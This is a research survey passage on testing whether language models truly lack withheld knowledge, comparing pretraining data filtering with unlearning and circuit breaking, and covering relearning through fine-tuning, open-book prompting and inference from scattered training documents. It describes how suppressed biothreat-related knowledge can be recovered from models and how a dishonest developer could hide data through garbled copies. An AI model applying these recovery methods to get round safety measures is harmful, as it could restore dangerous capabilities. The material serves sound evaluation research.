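The researchers also applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model. This further training preserves the model's internal activity on harmless text but redirects it on text about the target subject, so that the model can't process that text properly. One version, trained against deliberate attempts to bring the knowledge back, scored 24.44% in the cloze format, the same as the strongly filtered model. In multiple choice it scored 27.42%, eight points below the filtered model. An evaluator with only these scores could not tell which model had never learned the material, and might well pick the wrong one.

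The researchers then fine-tuned both sets of models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their ability to answer the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models act as a control, because they should have improved too if the articles had contained the answers. The circuit-broken models must therefore have had the knowledge before this fine-tuning.

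Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the scientific papers that the question writers had drawn on, making two passes through them, about 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. All the models improved. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training, but the filtered models were still noticeably below that level at the end. *Deep Ignorance* counts a model as tamper-resistant if it stays below the unfiltered model in this way, which is a weaker claim than that it can't learn the material. Rathi and Radford also found filtering more durable than unlearning in experiments with medical text. Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder still by actively suppressing the subject during pretraining as well as filtering it.

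The 305 million tokens are well under 1% of the text that the strong filter removed, if the removed documents were of average length. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because much of the removed text was ordinary biology and the papers are unusually relevant to the test. In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers checked the papers' relevance by fine-tuning instead on 80,000 documents from the annealing data that the classifier had rated as the most likely targets. At the same 150 million tokens, the documents raised scores less than the papers did, especially in the cloze format. The researchers expect this gap between the documents and the papers would narrow if someone had all the removed text.

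The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think good data would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### When the answer is in the prompt

A model might fail biology questions because it can't follow them, even when given the necessary facts. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the sensitive papers. The models answered them "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

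The filtered models scored close to chance closed-book, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when both were tested open-book. They could therefore read text about the subject, follow the questions and choose the right option. Their closed-book failure is therefore unlikely to be due to a general inability to understand the vocabulary or a habit of refusing anything about pathogens. Their open-book scores may have been slightly lower than the unfiltered model's because background knowledge helps a reader understand an abstract.

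When the researchers added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models often failed even with the abstract in the prompt. This suggests a test for suppression. A model that merely lacks a fact should be able to use it when the prompt supplies it, so a model that can't, but reads other subjects normally, has probably been altered to block the subject. A model that passes may still have suppressed knowledge, because someone could train it to withhold only what it learned in training. The suppression also didn't last, since none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with the open-book format.

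The open-book result limits the value of filtering for claims about what a model can do for its users, because a model connected to a search engine can find the missing text and use it. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, writes that the original paper may have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He still thinks filtering stops models from learning the material, but considers it insufficient for models that anyone can download and retrain, and expects it to become less effective as models grow more capable. One reader objected that a capable model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge from general chemistry or biology.

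### Teaching the model false biology

If removing true information makes a model worse at a subject, adding false information might make it worse still. The researchers had Claude rewrite the sensitive papers in two ways. The milder version replaced technical names and numbers with plausible errors. The stronger version filled the text with irrelevant school-level facts about the parts of a cell. One sample describes an invented bacterium that grows in small, orange, "square" colonies. The researchers mixed these documents into the annealing phase of strongly filtered models.

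The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other evaluations, they were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them. The researchers suspect that text in the style of biology papers made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions, and that unrelated errors spread across many documents didn't create a coherent false belief. The documents may also have taught some true biology. The researchers instructed Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged in the milder version, so those documents may have restored basic facts that the blocklist had removed.

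If the researchers' explanation is right, a model's score can rise without it learning any of the withheld facts. A small increase after further training would then be weak evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

### Knowledge and propensities

The researchers tested only one subject, using text-only models that were not fine-tuned as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of similar size. They measured knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. They also point out that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could extract.

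*Deep Ignorance* predicts that filtering will not work equally well for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Earlier in 2025, Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data of models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtered and unfiltered models from that work on 250 harmful requests, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance and usefulness. Without any attempt to bypass the models' safety training, the unfiltered model scored 0.16 and the filtered model 0.00. When the prompt included examples of a model complying with such requests, the unfiltered model scored 0.67 and the filtered model 0.85. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, both scored about 0.55.

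The researchers suggest that the difference is between *knowledge* and *propensities*. A model can usually learn a precise fact about a virus only from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents can leave a lasting gap. Rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, requires no particular fact, and a few examples in a prompt can be enough to bring it out. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence about propensities comes from small models. If it is correct, comparing a filtered model with its twin could support a claim that a model doesn't know how to do something, but would offer little support for a claim that it won't try.

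## Comparing how fast each model learns the withheld material

In *Deep Ignorance*, a filtered model and a circuit-broken one had the same cloze score but responded very differently to further training. A model that was never trained on a set of facts has to learn each one, so teaching it some of them should do little for the rest. If a model has learned the facts but suppresses them, a few examples may be enough to end the suppression, and it may then also recall facts that were not retaught.

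*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) expresses this in terms of information. A model that suppresses an ability and one that lacks it can start with the same score, but training has to add far more information to the one that lacks it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions in turn and trains on the right answer after each. Each right answer gives 2 bits of information to a model that was guessing blindly. A model that stops suppressing its knowledge after ten questions therefore absorbs about 20 bits, while one that has to learn every fact absorbs about 2,000. The paper's measure, excess description length, adds up the model's loss, in bits, on each answer before it trains on that answer, then subtracts the finished model's loss on the same answers.

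### Splitting the facts

To run the comparison, the evaluator divides the withheld facts at random into a taught part and an untaught part. The suspect model and a never-trained reference then go through the same further training on the taught part, and the evaluator tests both on the untaught part at intervals. *Excess recovery* after *t* steps of this training is

$$E(t) = S(t) - N(t)$$

where *S*(*t*) is the suspect's score on the untaught facts and *N*(*t*) is the reference's. Here is an invented example with 400 taught facts and 100 untaught ones, each with a four-option question:

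| Training steps | Suspect | Never-trained reference | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% | 1 point |
| 50 | 61% | 29% | 32 points |
| 200 | 70% | 31% | 39 points |

Before the training, the two models score about equally poorly. The reference then gains six points without being trained on any of the untaught answers, perhaps because it has become better at multiple choice. The suspect gains 44 points. The final gap of 39 points is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the original model, before unlearning, scores 80% after the same training, its advantage over the reference is 49 points, and the suspect has kept 39 of them, or about 80%.

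The definition compares scores rather than gains because gains depend on the starting point. Suppose an unlearned model starts at 5% because it avoids the right options, and further training stops this and raises its score to 31%. It gains 26 points and the reference gains six, but both finish at 31%, so the unlearned model has not shown knowledge of any extra facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem, that two unlearned models may start from different scores, by saving copies of each model throughout unlearning and comparing copies that have forgotten the same amount.

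The split works only if the taught facts don't imply the untaught ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, derived this requirement from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The training text gives 1948. If it had given 1949 instead, the weights after a successful removal should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

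$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the answer, θ is the original weights, *U* is the unlearning method and *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model. But if training on some facts brings back others that nobody could have guessed from them, the weights must still have contained information about the answers.

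### Facts that came back without being retaught

Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three unlearning methods: RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from the dates of twentieth-century events, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped or tested skills. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the model couldn't recover the facts just by relearning the exact wording.

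Deeb and Roger gave the unlearned model and the original model the same retraining, then measured recovery as the unlearned model's accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on those facts. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, recovery was above 88% with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other abilities. They concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the information.

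This ratio doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing, so it makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it was. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that guessed would have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score and still a large recovery for a model that was supposed to have lost the knowledge.

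Results for facts added by fine-tuning were different. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of people with randomly generated names, then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. A control model that had never learned these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model's accuracy was near 100%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of about 35%, which is close to the control's score. The 31.2% may be partly luck, because the researchers tried six learning rates, tested the model after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best result. The best of 36 scores from random guessing will usually be a few points above the 25% expected by chance, so the suspect and reference models must be given the same learning rates and tested equally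 often.

A never-trained reference is easier to produce for invented facts added by fine-tuning than for facts from pretraining, but the invented facts may also be easier to remove. A method could therefore pass the test on invented birthdays and still fail it on virology. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset, and fine-tuned facts aren't always so easy to remove.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *Distance Is Not Enough*, using TOFU's fictional authors and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Their reference model was trained only on the retain set, and they put every model through three kinds of further training. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how readily a model reproduces the original answers about the removed authors.

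| Further training | Never-trained reference | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| Retained facts only | 0.071 | 0.108 | 0.123 |
| Removed facts only | 0.085 | 0.175 | 0.139 |
| Both | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.755 |

The RMU model starts below the reference, so it would pass any test given only before the additional training. After training on a mixture of removed and retained facts, its excess recovery is 0.673. Part of the rise could in principle be new learning, because the mixture contained removed answers, but the reference had the same training and barely changed. The result depends heavily on the training data. When the same model is trained only on retained facts, its excess recovery is 0.052.

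A test like this needs evidence that it can detect well-hidden knowledge. To provide it, Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained the other half to suppress some of the birthdays while preserving the rest. The knowledge was certainly still there, because the layers that learned it hadn't changed. Suppression reduced accuracy on the target birthdays to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. However, they warn that a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might defeat the test, because retraining on some facts would then not recover the others. An excess recovery of zero therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

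### Recovery from retained data alone

Some unlearned models recover even when the further training contains none of the withheld data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From Dormant to Deleted* using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they removed 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes that a model is unlikely to recognise unless it has trained on them. The retrained model and several of the unlearned models each classified just under half of these correctly.

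The researchers then trained all the models further on the retained pictures. The retrained model's accuracy on the removed pictures did not change. Accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for the models unlearned with circuit breaking, with random labels and with SCRUB, a method that pushes a model's predictions on the removed data away from the original ones. The further training included no aeroplanes from the removed set, so these models must have kept what they learned from those pictures.

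The comparison required atypical pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues removed typical aeroplanes instead, the retrained model recognised nearly all of them from the start, so the unlearned model could not do noticeably better. Likewise, questions for a language model are useful in this test only if the reference model, which was never trained on the withheld material, gets them wrong.

They also added up to 100 of the removed pictures to the further training and tested on the others. The retrained model improved a little on the aeroplanes it hadn't been trained on, presumably because odd-looking aeroplanes have something in common. It didn't improve when the removed pictures came from all ten classes. An evaluator without a reference might have mistaken the improvement on aeroplanes for recovered knowledge.

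Recovery was weaker when the researchers replaced the retained pictures with new ones from the same source. The original training data seem to restore what the model learned alongside them better than new data do. Outside evaluators usually lack those data, so a failure to recover anything is weaker evidence when it comes from them than when it comes from the developer.

Language models can also recover in this way, as the circuit-broken models in *Deep Ignorance* did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as an overlooked cause of the effect. If that is right, evaluators should choose training text that resembles the withheld material in sentence structure as well as in subject.

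### Counting the training a model needs

The split into taught and untaught facts doesn't suit abilities such as reading Korean or writing computer code, which can't be divided into hundreds of independent facts. For these abilities, researchers train both models directly on the withheld material. Both will eventually reach a given level, so researchers compare how much of the material each one needs to get there.

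*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used this method to show how much a comparison of outputs can miss. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. A second model, trained only on the English, served as the never-trained reference. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference's predictions on both languages until the two models agreed almost perfectly. By the retrain-equivalence measure, which compares predictions, the result is close to ideal unlearning.

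When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference did. The same happened with arithmetic, where the withheld skills were multiplication and division. As a check, they also trained a model with random weights to imitate the reference in the same way, and it then learned the withheld material at about the reference's speed. Imitation therefore didn't cause the fast learning, which must have come from something left in the bilingual model's weights.

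The experiment also suggests a way to remove knowledge more thoroughly. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model, then trained a fresh model on its outputs (*distillation*). The fresh model learned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned one, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Starting from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model, instead of from nothing, saved computation. At its strongest, this version resisted relearning Korean as well as perfect filtering did, with 60–80% of the computation.

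Shilov and colleagues took their models trained on Wikipedia without biology and trained each one further on a mixture that was half biology. They directly counted how many biology tokens each model needed before it predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 million |
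| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out | 92 million |
| Biology confined to certain weights, which the researchers then deleted | 92 million |

The full training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The filtered models needed well over half of that, which is plausible for models learning the subject almost from scratch. The RMU model needed less than a tenth of it.

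The two filtered models also show how to test a restricted model by this method. A developer can train a second model with a stricter filter and use it as the reference, since no filter is perfect enough to guarantee that a model has never seen the subject. Here the model with the narrower filter had read articles on medicine and chemistry that probably contained some biology, and it needed about 8% fewer tokens. That difference amounts to 25 training steps out of 350, which is too small to establish much. A restricted model that learned the subject several times faster than the reference would suggest substantial leakage.

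### References that recover too

A model that never trained on the withheld data can also improve quickly, especially if it has learned something similar. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) measured this for classifiers that had unlearned a whole class of pictures. Instead of using pictures, the test generates random points in the space of the model's internal activity. It labels the points that the final layer classifies least confidently as the forgotten class, adds confidently classified points with their own labels, and retrains the final layer on both. If the earlier layers still group the forgotten pictures together, the retrained final layer may recognise them.

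To stop a model from scoring well by calling everything an aeroplane, they combine two quantities. *R<sub>f</sub>* is the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class, and *R<sub>r</sub>* is 1 minus any loss of accuracy on the others. The relearning score is

$$RS = \frac{2R_fR_r}{R_f+R_r}$$

A model that gains 80 points on the forgotten class without losing any on the other classes scores 0.89. If it makes the same gain but loses 40 points on the other classes, it scores 0.69. The researchers then subtract the score of a model retrained without the forgotten class to get their version of excess recovery.

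On CIFAR-10, the retrained models went from 0% to an average of 33% on the class they had never seen. Features that distinguish cats, dogs and lorries evidently help somewhat in recognising horses. Models unlearned with SCRUB also averaged 33%, so their average recovery is not evidence of leftover knowledge. Models unlearned with the Bad Teacher method averaged 96%, far more than general features can explain.

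The verdict on a method can change with the test. Dehghani and colleagues also ran an older test that rebuilds the forgotten class from five real pictures. These are the average accuracies on forgotten classes of TinyImageNet, a larger collection of pictures:

| Model | Random points | Five real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 35.8% | 59.2% |

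SCRUB's excess recovery is slightly negative with random points but 55 points with real pictures. Because a weak test can fail to revive knowledge that is there, an evaluator should treat the larger figure as the better estimate of what remains, provided that the reference went through the same test.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, report recovery as a ratio. They made image generators forget a category, trained them for 50 steps on 20 pictures from it, and measured how much more often each generator then produced that category. They divided this increase by the increase for a reference generator that had trained only on the retained pictures. For two versions of their own method, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.29 for the handwritten digit 1, and 1.36 and 1.53 for male faces. Generators treated with their method therefore recovered the digit more slowly than the reference generator learned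 it, but recovered male faces faster.

Each of these figures comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.29 is too small to be meaningful. Mandal and Gottwald take the low ratios as a sign that the digit was successfully unlearned. But gradient ascent had a ratio of exactly 0, the best possible, even though it had damaged its generator so badly that the images were unrecognisable.

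### Slow learning without ignorance

A ratio below 1, or a negative excess recovery, shows that the suspect learns more slowly than a model without the knowledge. If the suspect merely lacked the knowledge, it would learn at the same speed, so something else must be slowing it down.

Glarou and Jaggi produced this effect deliberately. Their method, DETER, filters medical documents out of pretraining but keeps the most medical ones for another purpose. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on those documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

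| Model | PubMed tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The DETER model looks twenty times more ignorant than the document-filtered model, even though only the DETER model trained on the withheld documents. A developer would therefore be wrong to say it had never been exposed to them. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether it contains less medical knowledge than the filtered model or has merely organised its knowledge in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. They aim to protect models that anyone can download, and for that purpose the distinction matters less than how much training it takes to relearn the material.

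The effect grew with model size, from about 3 times the tokens for the smallest models to 20 times for the largest. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at each size, so they can't estimate how much the figures would vary between pretraining runs. All the models reached the unfiltered model's level, and the absolute amounts are small, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the number used to pretrain the largest DETER model.

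One comparison at the smallest size shows that a model's initial score may be a poor predictor of its resistance. When the suppression steps shared some of the optimizer's running statistics with ordinary training, the loss on PubMed before fine-tuning was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 above when the statistics were separate. Yet the two versions needed nearly the same amount of fine-tuning, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as the filtered model. Almost all of the extra loss in the shared version disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

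A model may also learn slowly simply because unlearning has damaged it generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through different unlearning methods. Those that had changed mainly on the target subjects recovered well, with a gain of 27 percentage points for RMU. Those whose behaviour had changed on all subjects recovered little, because they had stopped working properly. Others recovered nothing because the unlearning had barely affected them, so they had nothing to regain. An evaluator who looked only at the gain would have confused both the damaged and the barely affected models with ones that lacked the knowledge.

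The model whose biology weights Shilov and colleagues had deleted was slightly worse than the filtered models at other subjects, so they checked it for general damage. They took copies of the filtered models from earlier in training, when they were as weak on those subjects as the model with deleted weights, and trained the copies on biology too. In the later stages, the model with deleted weights followed almost the same curve as the copy with the narrower filter. The check takes little extra work for any developer who saves copies during pretraining.

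Evaluators could use planted facts as a control here too, by inventing some medical facts and including them in the further training of both models. If the suspect model learns even these more slowly than the reference model, something is obstructing its learning of the whole subject, so its slowness on the real facts is not evidence that it didn't already know them.

### Fast learning without knowledge

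Further training can also raise a model's score without restoring any of the withheld facts. Unlearning may damage a model so badly that it picks options at random and scores 25%. A few hundred examples of any kind might repair it enough to eliminate implausible options and reach 40%. If the never-trained reference also scores 40%, the excess recovery is zero. Without that reference, the 15-point gain could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

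The reference can also show that repairing general damage doesn't fully explain why removed answers return. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent severely damaged the model's general abilities, cutting a measure of its usefulness to 0.199. Training on retained facts alone restored usefulness to 0.598 and raised the score for reproducing the removed answers from 0.086 to 0.284. The reference was just as useful, at 0.597, but scored only 0.063 on the removed answers. General competence therefore can't explain those answers, and most of the 0.284 must reflect knowledge that the repair made usable again.

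It is harder to separate learning the style of a test from learning its content. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed after 100,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel and far too little text to teach much medicine. The model had probably adjusted to the style of research papers, helped by whatever medical knowledge the filter had left. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the models already knew the style of Wikipedia and needed at least 85 million tokens. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a token count clearly means little unless both models already know the style of the text.

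Style can't account for all of DETER's slowdown. The researchers also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions, and when fine-tuning ended, the DETER model still had a higher loss than the document-filtered model. Its loss was no longer higher than the token-filtered model's, even though the token-filtered model had caught up on PubMed text about nine times sooner than the DETER model.

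As a precaution, evaluators can first train both models on the format, using questions about unrelated subjects, and start measuring only when the models' scores have stopped rising. The multiple-choice training in *Deep Ignorance* served a similar purpose. Evaluators can also ask for written answers to questions the models weren't trained on, which leaves much less room for guessing, and test a neighbouring subject at every step. If the suspect model gains as much on chemistry, which was never removed, as on the removed virology, the training has probably improved the model in general.

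## When a model never shown the data answers correctly

A restricted model may answer some questions about the withheld data correctly before any further training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, scored above chance on multiple-choice questions. Such a score doesn't prove that the filter failed, because a model can reach a right answer in several ways, only some of which refute the developer's claim.

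| Route to the answer | Example | What it means for a claim of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, and cues in the question | A Persian name suggests an Iranian birthplace | The claim can stand, but the test needs better wrong options |
| Near-copies and fragments that the filter missed | Many websites repeat the same definition of dyslexia with small changes | The data were not absent, and the developer has to filter again |
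| Patterns simple enough to continue | A list numbered in Roman numerals | The claim can stand, because the answer takes no knowledge of the deleted text |
| Inference from scattered documents | Distances to other cities identify a city as Paris | The data were absent, but the knowledge is not |
| Derivation from general principles | General chemistry implies how a particular compound will react | The knowledge is within reach unless the developer also withholds the principles |
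| Information in the prompt | Sample replies reveal which chatbot wrote them | The claim holds only for users who can't supply that information |

The routes can combine. A model may use a cue to narrow four options to two, then use a leftover fragment to help choose between them.

### Deleting a passage and testing for it again

The deletion experiment mentioned earlier, from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, gives the clearest measurements of near-copies and simple patterns. In detail, it had four steps:

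1. The researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document and gave the model 25 of them. If it produced the next 25 exactly, they recorded that opening. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 openings.
3. They deleted the recorded openings from the training set. The weakest filter deleted only exact copies of all 50 tokens. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of just five tokens with a recorded opening.
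4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test.

After exact deletion, the new models still completed up to 40% of the openings, which would be about 60,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. After the strictest deletion, the five-token rule, they completed about 1%, or roughly 1,500. Model size made little difference. But the five-token rule removed 31% of the training text, compared with 0.05% for exact deletion.

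Many of the openings that survived exact deletion came from templates. One genealogy website uses the same question about family origins on its pages for the Irish McSweeney family and the English Ragsdale family, so a model can still learn the wording from one page if the other is deleted. The researchers picked a few surviving openings at random, searched the original training set for similar text, and found near-copies of every one.

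Under stricter filters, more of the surviving openings were patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers checked this in three rough ways. They tested whether GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, could complete the same openings. They ran the same test on a model they had trained on a separate part of the web collection, and they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which openings merely continued a pattern. All three measures rose as the filter got stricter. If a model trained on other data can complete a passage, the passage is probably predictable, although the other data may also contain a copy.

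Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model reconstructed a passage except by copying neighbouring text or continuing a pattern. Their models are small by current standards, and exact completion is a demanding test. A near-copy that is too different to teach the wording can still teach the facts, so near-copies left in the training data probably matter more for claims about knowledge than these percentages suggest.

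The researchers also showed that a model can learn a text from a training set that contains no long piece of it. They chose three recent texts that existing models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 garbled copies of each and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on them.

Replacing random tokens worked best. The smallest model learned to complete one of the texts word for word even when half the tokens in every copy were replaced, because different copies preserved different tokens. Randomly switching letters between capitals and lower case also worked well, since it changes how the text splits into tokens. Cutting the text into short overlapping pieces, each surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed.

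An auditor who searches a training set for matching token sequences would miss all of this material. It is unlikely to arise by accident on this scale, and the researchers failed to produce the effect with natural text. The main risk is therefore a dishonest developer, though badly transcribed or misspelled copies could produce the same effect more weakly.

### Piecing together a fact that no document states

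A developer can delete every statement of a fact from the training data but leave evidence for it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dangerous fact about pathogens that a model might infer from descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. They tested this kind of inference, called *out-of-context reasoning*, with harmless facts. The evidence appears in training but not in the prompt, so the model has to combine it without seeing it all at once.

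In one task, researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these and other cities. One training example states that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. That places it on a circle around Sydney, and a few more distances leave only one possible location. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no single example revealed much about the location. After about 5,000 examples per city, the models named the right city 56% of the time when asked what City 50337 was. They could also often pick out a typical food of the country it was in.

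The researchers needed to know what score guessing would produce, because a model might say "Paris" for any unknown city. For most of their tests, they asked about the wrong code names and counted how often the model still gave the target answer. An evaluator can test a restricted model the same way, by asking the question about a different person or substance and checking whether the answer stays the same.

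Another task involved biased coins. Each result in the training data was a single flip, and the models had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. That takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models' answers were often wrong, but the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to the two options, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A test that records only the final answer would have missed much of this knowledge.

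Inference was unreliable, especially in GPT-3.5, which did worse than GPT-4 on all four tasks that both models attempted. After training on examples of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could define simple functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much harder inferences that matter for safety. Both models are now far out of date, and GPT-4's better results suggest that stronger models infer more, though the two may also have differed in architecture or fine-tuning.

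A model that fails to draw a conclusion from documents in its prompt might still have drawn it during training, so prompting can't replace the training test even if it is easier. When the researchers put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and allowed no step-by-step reasoning, it did worse than after training on them, and it essentially failed on the cities.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest a simple explanation for some of these results in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated several tasks with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and found that fine-tuning often amounted to adding one fixed direction, or *steering vector*, to the model's internal activity. They propose that this vector pushes the model towards a concept it already has, such as Tokyo, so the model can use what it knows about Tokyo when asked about the code name.

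*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work that looks similar. A model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it were living in that century.

If this explanation is right, the cities task shows that a model can attach a new name to a place it already knows. A restricted model that has never learned about a pathogen may have no existing concept of it to attach a name to, so assembling new knowledge about the pathogen could be much harder than identifying Paris. However, the explanation covers only some tasks, and a steering vector would not explain a long chain of reasoning.

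The result also depended on how the researchers trained the model. Adding trainable weights to every layer produced almost no inference on the cities and functions, while adding them to one well-chosen layer worked. Both approaches failed on a task where the model had to report that a hidden trigger changed its behaviour. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't make an inference.

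In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences. Models link concepts that occur together, whether or not they are related. A restricted model that infers some of the withheld facts may therefore give equally confident wrong answers about others, and an evaluator can see these errors only by looking at individual questions.

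### When the prompt supplies part of the answer

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) split the evidence between training and the prompt. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no sample replies: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put replies in one chatbot's style into the conversation and asked the model for its name.

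GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin after seeing replies in German, but it struggled with the other two names. After seeing the vowel replies, it was less likely to say "Axolotl" than before. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, struggled with all three.

The models had trained on the names, so this did not test absent data, but it shows how a prompt can supply information that a model needs. A restricted model might fail to name a missing ingredient in a procedure until a user pastes in the other steps. If likely users will have such partial information, the evaluator should include it in the test prompt. The evaluator must then measure the floor by giving the same prompt to a reference model that never trained on the data.

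### Deriving an answer from related material

Grammar is convenient for studying derivation because researchers can delete the sentences that contain a construction and leave related ones in place. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that small models trained on the remaining text still handled many of the deleted constructions well, by generalising from other sentences.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with more text. The study trained pairs of models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that show a particular grammatical rule. For three of the four rules, the filtered models did not reliably learn the rule from the other text, and their accuracy dropped to about chance or below once the training set reached 1.3 billion tokens. On words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence,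 accuracy at 5.6 billion tokens was 86% with the examples and 54% without them, where chance was 50%.

Experimenters can also look for the permitted text that makes a derivation possible. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training sentence counted for more or less. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it directly and ranked the rest by influence. They then retrained small models without the top 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the text.

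Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary did. This held for all 15 phenomena, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. The selected sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the phenomenon, not vocabulary. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that "The boy hurt his knee" supports a sentence like "The boy hurt himself".

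Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the training set when they retrained, so their result shows that the other sentences help but not whether they would be enough alone. A developer could combine the two steps by removing the direct statements of a fact, finding the most influential documents that remain, and retraining without those as well. If the model then stops answering correctly, it had probably inferred the fact from those documents.

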